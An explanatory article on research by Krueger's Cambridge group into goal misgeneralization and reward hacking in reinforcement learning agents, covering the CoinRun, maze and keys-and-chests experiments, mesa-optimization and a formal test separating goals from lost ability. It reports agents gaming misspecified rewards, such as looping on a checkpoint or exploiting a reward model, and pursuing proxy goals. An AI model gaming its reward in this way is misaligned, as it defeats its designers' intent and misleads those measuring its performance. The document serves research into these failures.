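# Cambridge and Mila research on goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

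## The research group and the reinforcement learning it builds on

Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking are two ways a machine learning system can become good at something its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the designers reward the right behaviour during training, but the system pursues a different goal in situations unlike those it trained on. In reward hacking, the system scores well on a stand-in for the designers' goal but does worse on the goal itself. A research group led by the computer scientist David Krueger at the University of Cambridge, together with collaborators elsewhere, produced an early demonstration of goal misgeneralization and a formal definition of reward hacking.

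Krueger studied deep learning, or machine learning with many-layered neural networks, at the University of Montreal and at Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. Krueger's teachers there were Yoshua Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville, according to Mila's profile, *David Scott Krueger*. The doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), collects four papers on how neural networks generalize and how to represent their uncertainty. In the introduction, Krueger presents the papers as contributions to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user wants, but admits that alignment was not the main reason for choosing these projects. The thesis does not include the work Krueger did chiefly for alignment. Some of that work dates from a 2018 internship under Jan Leike on the AI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

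Krueger became an assistant professor at Cambridge in June 2021, half a year before the date on the thesis. The group was part of the university's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. On the lab's website, Krueger listed the group's interests, which included reward modeling, reward gaming, and "elaborating and evaluating speculative concerns about more advanced future AI systems". Krueger left Cambridge in September 2024 and joined the University of Montreal and Mila that November. Few of the group's papers came from a single institution. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, had six authors, but only Krueger and the first author, Lauro Langosco, listed Cambridge as their affiliation.

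### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, its environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In this research, the policy is usually a neural network.

Picture a grid of three squares by three. The agent starts in the bottom left square and a coin lies in the top right one. The state consists of the positions of the agent and the coin, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode; every other move gives 0. The agent's task is to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted:

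$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for move $t$, counting from zero, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route to the coin takes four moves and has a return of $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. A route two moves longer has a return of $0.9^5 \times 10 = 5.90$. Without discounting, both routes would have a return of 10, so the agent would not be rewarded more for taking the shorter one. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call an agent trained this way myopic.

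The policy is a neural network that starts out behaving more or less at random, and training adjusts its weights bit by bit. Langosco and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. It has two components, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which outputs a probability for each action in a given state. The critic estimates the return that the actor will collect from that state onward. Suppose the agent stands in the middle square, the critic's estimate is 5, and the agent happens to go up and then right, onto the coin. The return from the middle square is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, which is 4 more than the estimate. This difference is called the advantage. Because it is positive, the algorithm makes the move up from the middle square more likely in future and shifts the critic's estimate from 5 toward 9. If the agent had gone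 up but then wandered about and collected only 2, the advantage would have been −3, and the algorithm would have made the move up less likely.

The word "proximal" refers to a limit on each adjustment, which keeps one lucky episode from changing the policy too much. If the actor gave the move up a probability of 0.25, then with the common setting of 20% the algorithm gives no credit for raising that probability above 0.30 until the agent has played fresh episodes. Once training ends, the actor plays alone and pursues whatever goal training happened to leave in its weights, because its choices no longer depend on the reward function.

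### A wrong reward, or a right one that fits several goals

That goal can be unwanted because the reward function was wrong, which is called reward misspecification. Suppose the designer of the grid worries that the coin is too hard to find and adds a bonus for each entry into the middle square, as a sign of progress. With a bonus of 1, passing through the middle on the way to the coin has a return of 8.19, while stepping in and out of the middle square forever has a return of 4.74. With a bonus of 2, the returns are 9.09 and 9.47, so the best policy is to keep stepping in and out and never reach the coin. Krueger describes a very similar case in the thesis, from a boat-racing video game that gave points for crossing checkpoints. An agent learned to cross the same checkpoint over and over, crashing as it went, without getting any further round the track.

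But even a correct reward function can fail to determine which goal the agent learns. If the reward is again 10 for the coin and 0 for anything else, and the coin lies in the top right corner in every training episode, then "go to the coin" and "go to the top right corner" both have a return of 7.29, so the rewards don't favour either. If the coin is then moved to the top left corner, an agent that pursues the coin reaches it in two moves and gets 9. An agent that has learned to go right twice and then up twice still crosses the grid competently, but it arrives at an empty corner and gets 0. (An agent that had learned to go up first would pick up the coin by accident, a complication that the real experiments also have to allow for.) Langosco and colleagues found this pattern in a video game called CoinRun.

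The corner is a proxy goal, meaning that it fits the training situations about as well as the intended goal but differs from it elsewhere. The changed grid is out of distribution because it differs systematically from the situations the agent saw in training. An agent that only bumped into walls there would have a different problem, a capability generalization failure, because it would no longer be able to pursue any goal competently.

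Misspecification and misgeneralization need different fixes. In the example with the bonus of 2, the designer has to correct the reward function. When the coin never moves, the reward function is already correct, so the designer has to vary the training episodes or find a learning method that happens to favour the intended goal. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because one could say that a designer who never moves the coin has specified the task badly. Langosco and colleagues write that more varied environments may be necessary "to specify" the behaviour they intend, and Krueger also treats training criteria that several different solutions satisfy equally well as a matter of specification. These points leave intact the narrower claim that a correct reward function does not guarantee an agent that pursues what the function rewards.

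### Mesa-optimization

The idea that a trained network might have its own goal predates these experiments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training algorithms are optimizers in this sense, since they search through possible network weights. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. A trained network usually need not be an optimizer, but it could be one if training happened to produce a network that makes and compares plans.

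Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and called the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion training uses to select the network. The two can differ because programmers write only the base objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making them match, and outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers intend. In their toy example, which resembles the grid, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors are red during training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for the doors or for the red objects.

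Goal misgeneralization does not require the network to be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs internally, whereas Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. In their definition, the agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward. A network that had only learned reflexes for approaching red things could meet that definition as well as one that planned how to reach them. This makes the claim easier to test, but also weaker. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep its objective in new situations because it computes its actions from that objective, and this reasoning does not apply to a set of reflexes. A behavioural definition also needs some way to avoid being trivial, because one can describe any system, even a bottle cap, as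 optimizing for exactly what it does.

### Earlier work on learned rewards and hidden incentives

Krueger had touched on both problems before the Cambridge group existed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which he worked on during the DeepMind internship, proposed learning reward functions instead of writing them by hand. A user judges the agent's behaviour, a network called the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the agent trains on the predictions while the reward model is still learning. The agenda assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Where users can't judge outcomes unaided, agents trained on simpler tasks would help, for instance by summarizing the plot of a novel that the next agent has written. Leike, Krueger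 and colleagues called the gaming of reward models possibly the approach's greatest weakness. They reproduced an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model collected more and more predicted reward while its real game score fell sharply. They also described a "reward-result gap", in which behaviour goes wrong even though the reward is correct. This resembles goal misgeneralization, though most of the causes they list are ordinary failures of learning, such as sparse rewards, too little exploration or training that stalls. A year later, Hubinger and colleagues described a misaligned mesa-optimizer as one kind of reward-result gap.

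A second study asked what happens when a learner can change the data it will later see. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by predicting better, or by turning its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, called an incentive of the latter kind hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. Their test for reinforcement learning was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

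| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point at once and loses a full point on the next move. The agents had a discount factor of 0, meaning they valued only immediate reward, so they ought to defect, and with plain training they almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and at intervals overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations the agents now often cooperated, in effect giving up immediate reward for later reward, although neither the reward nor the discount factor had changed. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each action's worth, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs the agent went on cooperating 80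 to 90% of the time. This happens because an agent mostly repeats its last move, so its experience of cooperating comes mainly from rounds after it had cooperated (reward 0), and its experience of defecting mainly from rounds after it had defected (reward −1/2). Defecting can then appear no better than cooperating. The researchers concluded that a performance measure specifies only the goal, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps to determine how the agent pursues it.

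They also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to another copy of the environment at every step so that a different learner collects the benefit of its investment. In the prisoner's dilemma, this restored cooperation to near its original level in most settings. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had raised accuracy but also made the users' interests and the make-up of the audience drift faster. Some drift was certain because, in the simulation, showing a user an article always increases that user's interest in its topic. The experiment is evidence that a change of training method can speed up drift, but much weaker evidence about how real recommenders behave.

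## The CoinRun, maze and keys experiments

A convincing demonstration of goal misgeneralization needs an agent that stays competent when its surroundings change, because otherwise nobody can tell what goal it had. Agents that learn to play video games often fail on new levels because they have memorized the ones they practised on. Langosco and colleagues therefore adapted their four demonstrations from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels.

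Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen at OpenAI in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they removed its variety by training agents on levels in a fixed order. An agent started each episode on the first level, moved to the next if it succeeded, and started over if it failed. In most of the games, agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

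In ordinary Procgen training, each episode uses a level from a large pool. Levels differ in their layout, graphics, and where and when objects and enemies appear, so the agent can't rely on a memorized sequence of moves and has to learn to cross gaps and dodge enemies wherever they turn up. Agents can need as many as 10,000 training levels before they do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the goal misgeneralization paper, report training on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which gave their agents enough training to become good at the games.

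However, this variety only teaches the agent about the things that vary. If the program shuffles the platforms, monsters and scenery but never moves the coin, the agent can learn to cross any terrain while its goal stays as ambiguous as in the three-by-three grid. Goal misgeneralization requires both the general skill and the ambiguous goal.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past lava and moving monsters to a coin at the far right, next to a wall. Touching an obstacle kills the agent. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed the game this way in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure how well agents cope with new levels, so the fixed coin predates the work on goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues kept the coin at the right end in training,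 then moved it to a random reachable place for the test.

In the test the agents still ran, jumped and dodged well, but they mostly ignored the coin and carried on to the right end. This happened consistently across ten training runs with different random seeds. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their paper *CoinRun* (2023) shows an agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin sits in plain view behind it. The obvious description is that the agent has learned the proxy goal "move right", and separate tests by Langosco and colleagues favour this over "go to the wall at the end", which would also fit the behaviour. Either proxy goal matches the reward perfectly in training.

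A complication is that an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate alone is weak evidence about its goal. In 50,000 test levels, Armstrong and colleagues' agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. That might look like an agent that wants the coin and often fails to reach it. But a crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down got the coin 55.50% of the time. The remaining 3.63 percentage points could easily come from the trained agent's better dodging. (Armstrong and colleagues were promoting the company Aligned AI's own algorithm as a solution, so a poor result for the ordinary agent suited them. Still, they trained that agent much as Langosco and colleagues had.)

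The crude program isn't an ideal comparison because it differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in goal. Langosco and colleagues instead estimated how often a policy would collect the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Such a policy would collect the coin only by accident. As a made-up example, suppose an agent runs past an invisible coin in 40 levels out of 100. If it also runs past a visible coin in 40 levels, seeing the coin apparently makes no difference. If it runs past a visible coin in only 30, seeing the coin changed the outcome in about 10 levels.

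Langosco and colleagues found a gap of the latter kind. Even when the coin had always been at the right end in training, the failure rate was lower than the invisible-coin baseline, so it is slightly too strong to say that the agent ignores the coin. The coin may attract the agent a little, or it may only confuse it. The researchers counted a level as goal misgeneralization only if the agent both missed the coin and reached the end, so an agent that saw a coin in an odd place and got stuck would lower the count without being attracted to the coin.

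In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment at DeepMind and did not find even this much. Their agents earned nearly the same reward in the test whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they hit it only by chance. The discrepancy could have several causes, since Shah, Varma and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a network with a memory, and compared average rewards instead of counting failures. I don't think it matters much.

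Under either result, "move right" predicts what the agent does far better than "get the coin".

Readers of the first write-up, the blog post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Jack Koch's username), mostly agreed. Jacob Hilton, one of Procgen's creators, commented that he had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. Hilton's other comments were about the post's attempts to look inside the network, where the evidence was less clear.

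### How many random coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues then tested how much variation in the coin's position would prevent the failure. They trained several agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of each agent's training levels (0, 2, 3, 6 and 11% in the first version of the paper). They then evaluated every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. They counted goal misgeneralization as before, and separately counted capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

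Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi estimated from the graph that 2% had cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that capability failures had become more frequent, and guessed that a few randomly placed coins might teach an agent that running right is not enough, before it becomes competent at anything more complicated.

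It is a little surprising that 2% does so much, because the agent has very little to gain. Suppose an agent that always runs right gets a randomly placed coin 59% of the time, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, and gets every coin at the right end. With 2% random levels, its average reward is

$$10 \times (0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.59) \approx 9.92$$

Ignoring discounting and deaths at the right end, an agent that always gets the coin would average 10, so switching goals improves the score by less than 1%. One plausible reason training picks up such a small difference is that it is concentrated in a few levels. When the agent runs past a coin, it gets 0 where the critic may have predicted close to 10, and an advantage that negative changes the policy a lot.

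Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that when levels that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level is still nearly optimal in training. A training method that only gets close to the optimum could therefore settle on that policy. The theorem doesn't address which policies networks tend to learn, so it doesn't conflict with the CoinRun result, where distinguishing levels were evidently not rare enough at 2% for the agents to settle on the proxy goal.

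### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In Procgen's Maze game, the agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. The game builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which removes walls at random until a single path connects any two squares. Following a suggestion by Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it on the normal game, which places the cheese at random.

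In the test, the agents ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. The inferred proxy goal is a location, whereas in CoinRun it was a direction. An agent can run right by repeating nearly the same action, but the route to the corner of an unfamiliar maze can lead left or down for a while, so an agent that only pressed "up" and "right" would soon get stuck. Koch and colleagues at first put both games in one category, in which a simple pattern of actions replaces the reward. In the discussion of the blog post, adamShimi objected that finding the corner of a maze seems considerably more complex than moving right, and the published paper treats the corner as a separate kind of proxy.

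The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, varying the region's size from 1, where the cheese never moves, to 16. As the region grew, the agents earned more reward in fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.

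This looks much worse than the CoinRun result, but the two experiments vary different things. In CoinRun, the few random coins could lie anywhere in the level, just as in the test. In the maze, a moderately sized cheese region never includes the lower left, so a mouse that walks to the upper right and only then starts looking for cheese would do well in every training maze. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because narrow variation worked in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of every training level, their agents learned to get it wherever it was. Agents may learn to head for a corner more readily than for the right end, or the different training algorithms may matter, but the published results don't settle this.

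Koch and colleagues acknowledged that it seems unreasonable to expect an agent to know that the coin is what counts if the coin never moves in training. They answered that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and that complex, realistic environments probably also contain proxies that track the reward in training but not later. That seems right, but the cheese region experiment is a stronger answer. When the cheese moved even a little during training, the agents had evidence that the corner was not what earned the reward, but they still relied on location.

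### A yellow gem or a red line

In the other maze experiment, the target is placed at random in each maze, so its position can't serve as a cue. In training, the agent is rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. In the test, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line replace it, also placed at random, so the agent can follow either the colour or the shape of its old target.

The agents chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time (n=102). This figure excludes cases in which the only way to the gem led through the red line, since touching the line there would not reveal a preference. Occasionally an agent got stuck in a corner. The inferred proxy goal is "go to the yellow object". Koch and colleagues report the same preference for colour but describe the objects differently, with a yellow gem in training and a choice between a yellow star and a red gem in the test.

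Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. A designer who wanted it to collect yellow things would have no complaint. The training reward was correct for both goals, so it could not determine which one the agent learned. That depended on the agent's inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Later researchers investigated where the bias toward colour comes from.

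Different training data may override such a bias. adamShimi suggested adding objects of the same colour but different shapes. If those objects gave no reward, colour would no longer reliably predict reward, and the agent would have a reason to learn the shape. This is the same remedy as moving the coin, but the designer first has to think of colour as a possible proxy.

### Keys and chests

In the three experiments so far, the proxy goal fits the training reward perfectly, but in Keys and Chests the proxy is only a means to the reward. Matthew Barnett first proposed the environment, and Langosco and colleagues built it from a Procgen game called Heist. The agent moves through a maze and collects keys by touching them. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening chests gives a reward.

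Training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes have twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with 3 keys and 6 chests, the agent can open at most 3 chests, and each key lets it open one more. It therefore does well by collecting every key and opening whatever chests are nearby. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, only the first 3 keys are useful.

The trained agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The detour gains nothing and delays the reward for the chest. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step delay lowers the value of that reward by about 5%. Sometimes the agents did much worse. Koch and colleagues saw them spend the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys shown in the inventory display in the upper right corner of the screen, with a chest still unopened.

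Koch and colleagues summarized the agents' goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The second half is necessary because an agent that cared only about keys would never have earned anything in training, but it makes the goal vague. adamShimi suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" instead, and asked whether the agents did open all the chests when the inventory didn't distract them. A precise statement of the goal matters for predicting what the agents would do in a third environment, such as one where keys are plentiful but dangerous to reach. Either description is precise enough to support the narrower point that the agents overvalue keys.

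### When to expect the failure

Langosco and colleagues built or chose all of these environments to produce goal misgeneralization. They fixed the cheese in a corner, removed the yellow line and reversed the ratio of keys to chests. The experiments show that the failure is possible in capable agents with a correct reward function, but not how common it is. CoinRun is the closest to a natural case, since OpenAI had put the coin at the right end for other reasons. jbkjr and Langosco also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had already trained and published, and it ran past the coin in the same way. (Hilton pointed out that this agent was trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so more than the position of the coin had changed.) Even so, one suitable game out of 16 is too little evidence to estimate how often the failure occurs.

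In place of a frequency, Langosco and colleagues offer two necessary conditions:

1. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise the agent tends to memorize simple sequences of actions, and in a new environment it fails without pursuing any goal.
2. There must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the test. The agent did well in training, so whatever goal it appears to pursue must have matched the reward there.

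They consider both conditions weak, because almost every real-world problem calls for diverse training and complex environments are full of proxies. If so, the conditions rule out very little, and most of the uncertainty is about which goal the agent learns when several fit. The diversity in the first condition makes goal misgeneralization possible, but a different kind of diversity corrects it in the coin experiment. New platforms and monsters improve the agent's skill, while only new coin positions correct its goal. A designer who adds variety without a particular proxy in mind could therefore produce a more capable agent with the same wrong goal.

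Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy might depend on simpler features, or on features that the network's inductive bias favours. It might also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often or sooner. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love. Eating rich food used to be a good proxy for maximizing one's descendants, and it is simpler and gives quicker feedback. Koch and colleagues had also guessed that larger networks may be less prone to this failure when the true reward is hard to predict, because they can model it better.

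Keys fit the idea of a denser proxy, since an agent must always find a key before it can open a chest. The agent never gets reward for a key, so the density must affect learning indirectly, plausibly through the critic. Once the critic has learned that holding a key leads to reward, its estimate goes up whenever the agent picks one up, and the actor learns to pick up keys. "Move right" fits the idea of a simpler proxy. It is harder to say why yellow should be simpler than diagonal, or a corner simpler than cheese, without first looking at what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues had no separate measure of simplicity to predict the proxy in advance, and they left it to future experiments to find out which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

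## How the paper separates a wrong goal from lost ability

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues could measure goal misgeneralization directly by counting runs where the agent missed the coin but reached the right end of the level. This works only if the researcher has already guessed the proxy goal. A general definition needs a way to distinguish an agent pursuing an unknown goal from one that has lost its competence. Krueger proposed borrowing a method from *Agents and Devices* (2018) by Orseau, McGill and Legg, and Laurent Orseau then joined the project and tested the method.

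### Two ways to explain a trajectory

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people explain some systems mechanically and others by their beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues turned this distinction into a calculation. They call a system a device if one describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if one describes it by the function it optimizes. This meaning of "agent" is narrower than the usual one in reinforcement learning.

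A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well just by reacting to the board, but it counts as an agent because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list of numbers needed to describe it mechanically. A system can therefore be an agent without planning, which fits a definition based only on behaviour.

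The calculation starts from a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system observed and did. It then scores two families of explanations:

1. For every candidate reward function $R$, work out how probable the trajectory would be if the system were pursuing $R$. Multiply by a prior $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, the weight that $R$ has before anyone sees the behaviour, and add up the results.
2. Do the same for every candidate device $d$, meaning a fixed policy, with its own prior $\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$.

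Langosco and colleagues call the two sums the agent mixture and the device mixture:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\; p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\; p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. If the reward is low but the probability under the device mixture, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is higher on average, the policy has lost its ability.

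For the first step, one has to decide how reliably a system pursues its goal. Orseau and colleagues assume that it takes one of the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$, and they average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. Suppose a system makes ten moves on a grid, and each is the only best move toward a certain square. The probability of the moves given that goal is

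$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{10}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{11}$$

If there are 100 equally likely goals, the agent mixture gives the ten moves a probability of at least $1/1{,}100$. A device that picks one of four directions at random would produce the same moves with probability $1/4^{10}$, or about one in a million. Spreading probability over 100 goals lowers the agent mixture's figure, but one goal then accounts for all ten moves.

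A goal-based description has to predict the behaviour better than a mechanical one does, and a sensible prior gives little weight to contrived goals. This also answers the worry that one can describe anything, even a bottle cap, as optimizing for exactly what it does.

### The gridworld test

Orseau computed both mixtures for a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four possible moves. Each candidate goal was to be at a particular square, and all had equal prior weight. The candidate devices could detect only whether the square directly ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

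For this test, the researchers wrote scripts that imitated four kinds of behaviour instead of training a network. In the first, the system takes the shortest path to a goal in its usual place. In the second, the goal has moved but the system still goes to the old place. The third imitates a policy that has memorized a single route. From an unfamiliar start, it moves at random for up to 50 steps, and if it reaches the memorized route, it follows it. In the fourth, the system goes straight to the goal wherever it is.

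The scores are negative logarithms of the two mixtures, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability generalization failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule if agents and devices are equally likely to begin with. Writing $A$ and $D$ for the two scores,

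$$p(\text{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{A - D}}$$

For goal misgeneralization, $A - D$ is $14.1 - 30 = -15.9$. The agent mixture makes the trajectory about 8 million times more probable than the device mixture does, so the result is practically 1. For the policy that lost its ability, $A - D$ is $72 - 69 = 3$, which gives $1/(1 + e^{3}) \approx 0.047$. This differs from the table's 0.0674 because the published scores are rounded. The exact value of $A - D$ could be anything from 2 to 4, and 2.63 gives 0.0674.

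Low test reward, the other half of the definition, is needed to distinguish the misgeneralizing policy from the robust one, because both pursue a goal competently and the mixtures therefore don't separate them.

The result in the third row is much closer than the others. Any given sequence of fifty random moves in four directions has a probability of $1/4^{50}$, whose negative logarithm is 69.3. The device mixture explains the wandering about as well as chance does, and the agent mixture does slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues had found the same for a random walk of 100 steps, with scores of 144.11 for the agent mixture and 141.64 for the device mixture, and they remarked that random behaviour is hard to explain either way. The policy counts as a device mainly because no goal explains it. A moderate change to the priors could reverse that classification, whereas reversing the one for the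 misgeneralizing policy would require changing the priors by a factor of millions.

The test shows that the definition gives the intended answers in clear cases. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because they can be partly competent or competent only in some places, and none of the four scripts behaves that way.

### What the critic values and what the actor does

For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of the trained agent instead of computing the mixtures. The critic estimates future reward, and the actor chooses the moves. The conference version of their paper lists three possible explanations for the failure: the actor might be correctly following a critic with the wrong values, the critic might be right and the actor wrong, or both might be wrong.

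To test the critic, the researchers gave it 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A high estimate at the end was correct in training, because an agent that got there was about to touch the coin, but the estimate wrongly stays high when the coin is gone.

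The researchers also calculated which pixels most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat this as weaker evidence, partly because the direction of the influence was hard to interpret (deadly buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate). They also acknowledge that the coin may matter somewhat.

To test the actor, the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An actor that shared the critic's values would stop there, or go back after passing through. Instead, the agent walked through and kept moving to the right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the true rate of stopping is very probably below 3%.

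The critic's proxy is being at the wall, while the actor's is moving right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The two parts share the layers that process the image, but they can learn different proxies because each has its own layers on top and its own task. The critic has to predict reward, and a nearby wall predicts it perfectly. The actor has to pick moves, and in training the way to the wall was always to the right. Nothing lay beyond the wall in training, so the critic never corrected the actor there.

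Repairing the critic may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every state. The result also makes it awkward to speak of a single goal inside the network. Their definition avoids this problem because it depends only on behaviour, which the actor alone determines after training.

### Where the definition is weak

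Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. On a grid, one can list the squares as possible goals. In CoinRun, the list might include the coin, the wall, the right-hand side, staying alive and any combination of these, and it isn't obvious where to stop. If the list leaves out the agent's actual goal, the agent can look like a device.

In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the choice of prior determines whether a system counts as an agent or a device. The system heads for one balloon, then turns round and goes to another. If the prior allows occasional changes of goal, the agent mixture scores 30.3 against 64.5 for the device mixture (lower is better), so the system is clearly an agent. If the goal must stay fixed, the agent mixture scores 92.1, and the system counts as a device. The gridworld test used fixed goals, but an agent that collects keys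 and then opens chests would probably need a prior that allows its goal to change.

The result also depends on which devices are considered. The gridworld devices could see only one cell ahead, so they could not head for a distant square. A device that knew its own position could store the right move for every square, and would look just like an agent going to the corner. Orseau and colleagues discuss the extreme case, where the devices include every possible computer program. Some of those programs work out the best way to reach a goal, so the device mixture can imitate any agent at a fixed disadvantage. They suggest penalizing slow programs, which weakens this effect. They also call the resulting probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

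The definition may not cover even CoinRun, the best-known example. When Orseau and colleagues scored a system that walks along walls, a simple reflex explained its behavior far better than a goal of avoiding walls did (20.09 against 45.55). "Move right" could be a reflex too. It probably still counts as an agent's goal, because the CoinRun agent also has to time its jumps and dodge monsters, and a mechanical rule for doing all that from raw pixels would be long. But nobody has done the calculation, which would take a lot of computing time. One version of the method involves training a separate agent for each candidate goal. Training one Procgen agent took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so even a short list of 400 candidate goals would take about 12,000 hours.

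Several goals can also fit the same behaviour. The definition still applies, because the agent mixture adds up all the goals and needn't single one out, but the ambiguity limits what one can predict. "Move right" and "go to the wall" produce the same behaviour in every ordinary CoinRun level, and a permeable wall was needed to distinguish them. In a later revision of the paper, the CoinRun result "suggests" that the agent learned to move right, where earlier versions had "demonstrates". The ambiguity matters when the goals would lead to different behaviour in some future situation. Some of it is harmless, because doubling every reward changes the reward function but not the behaviour.

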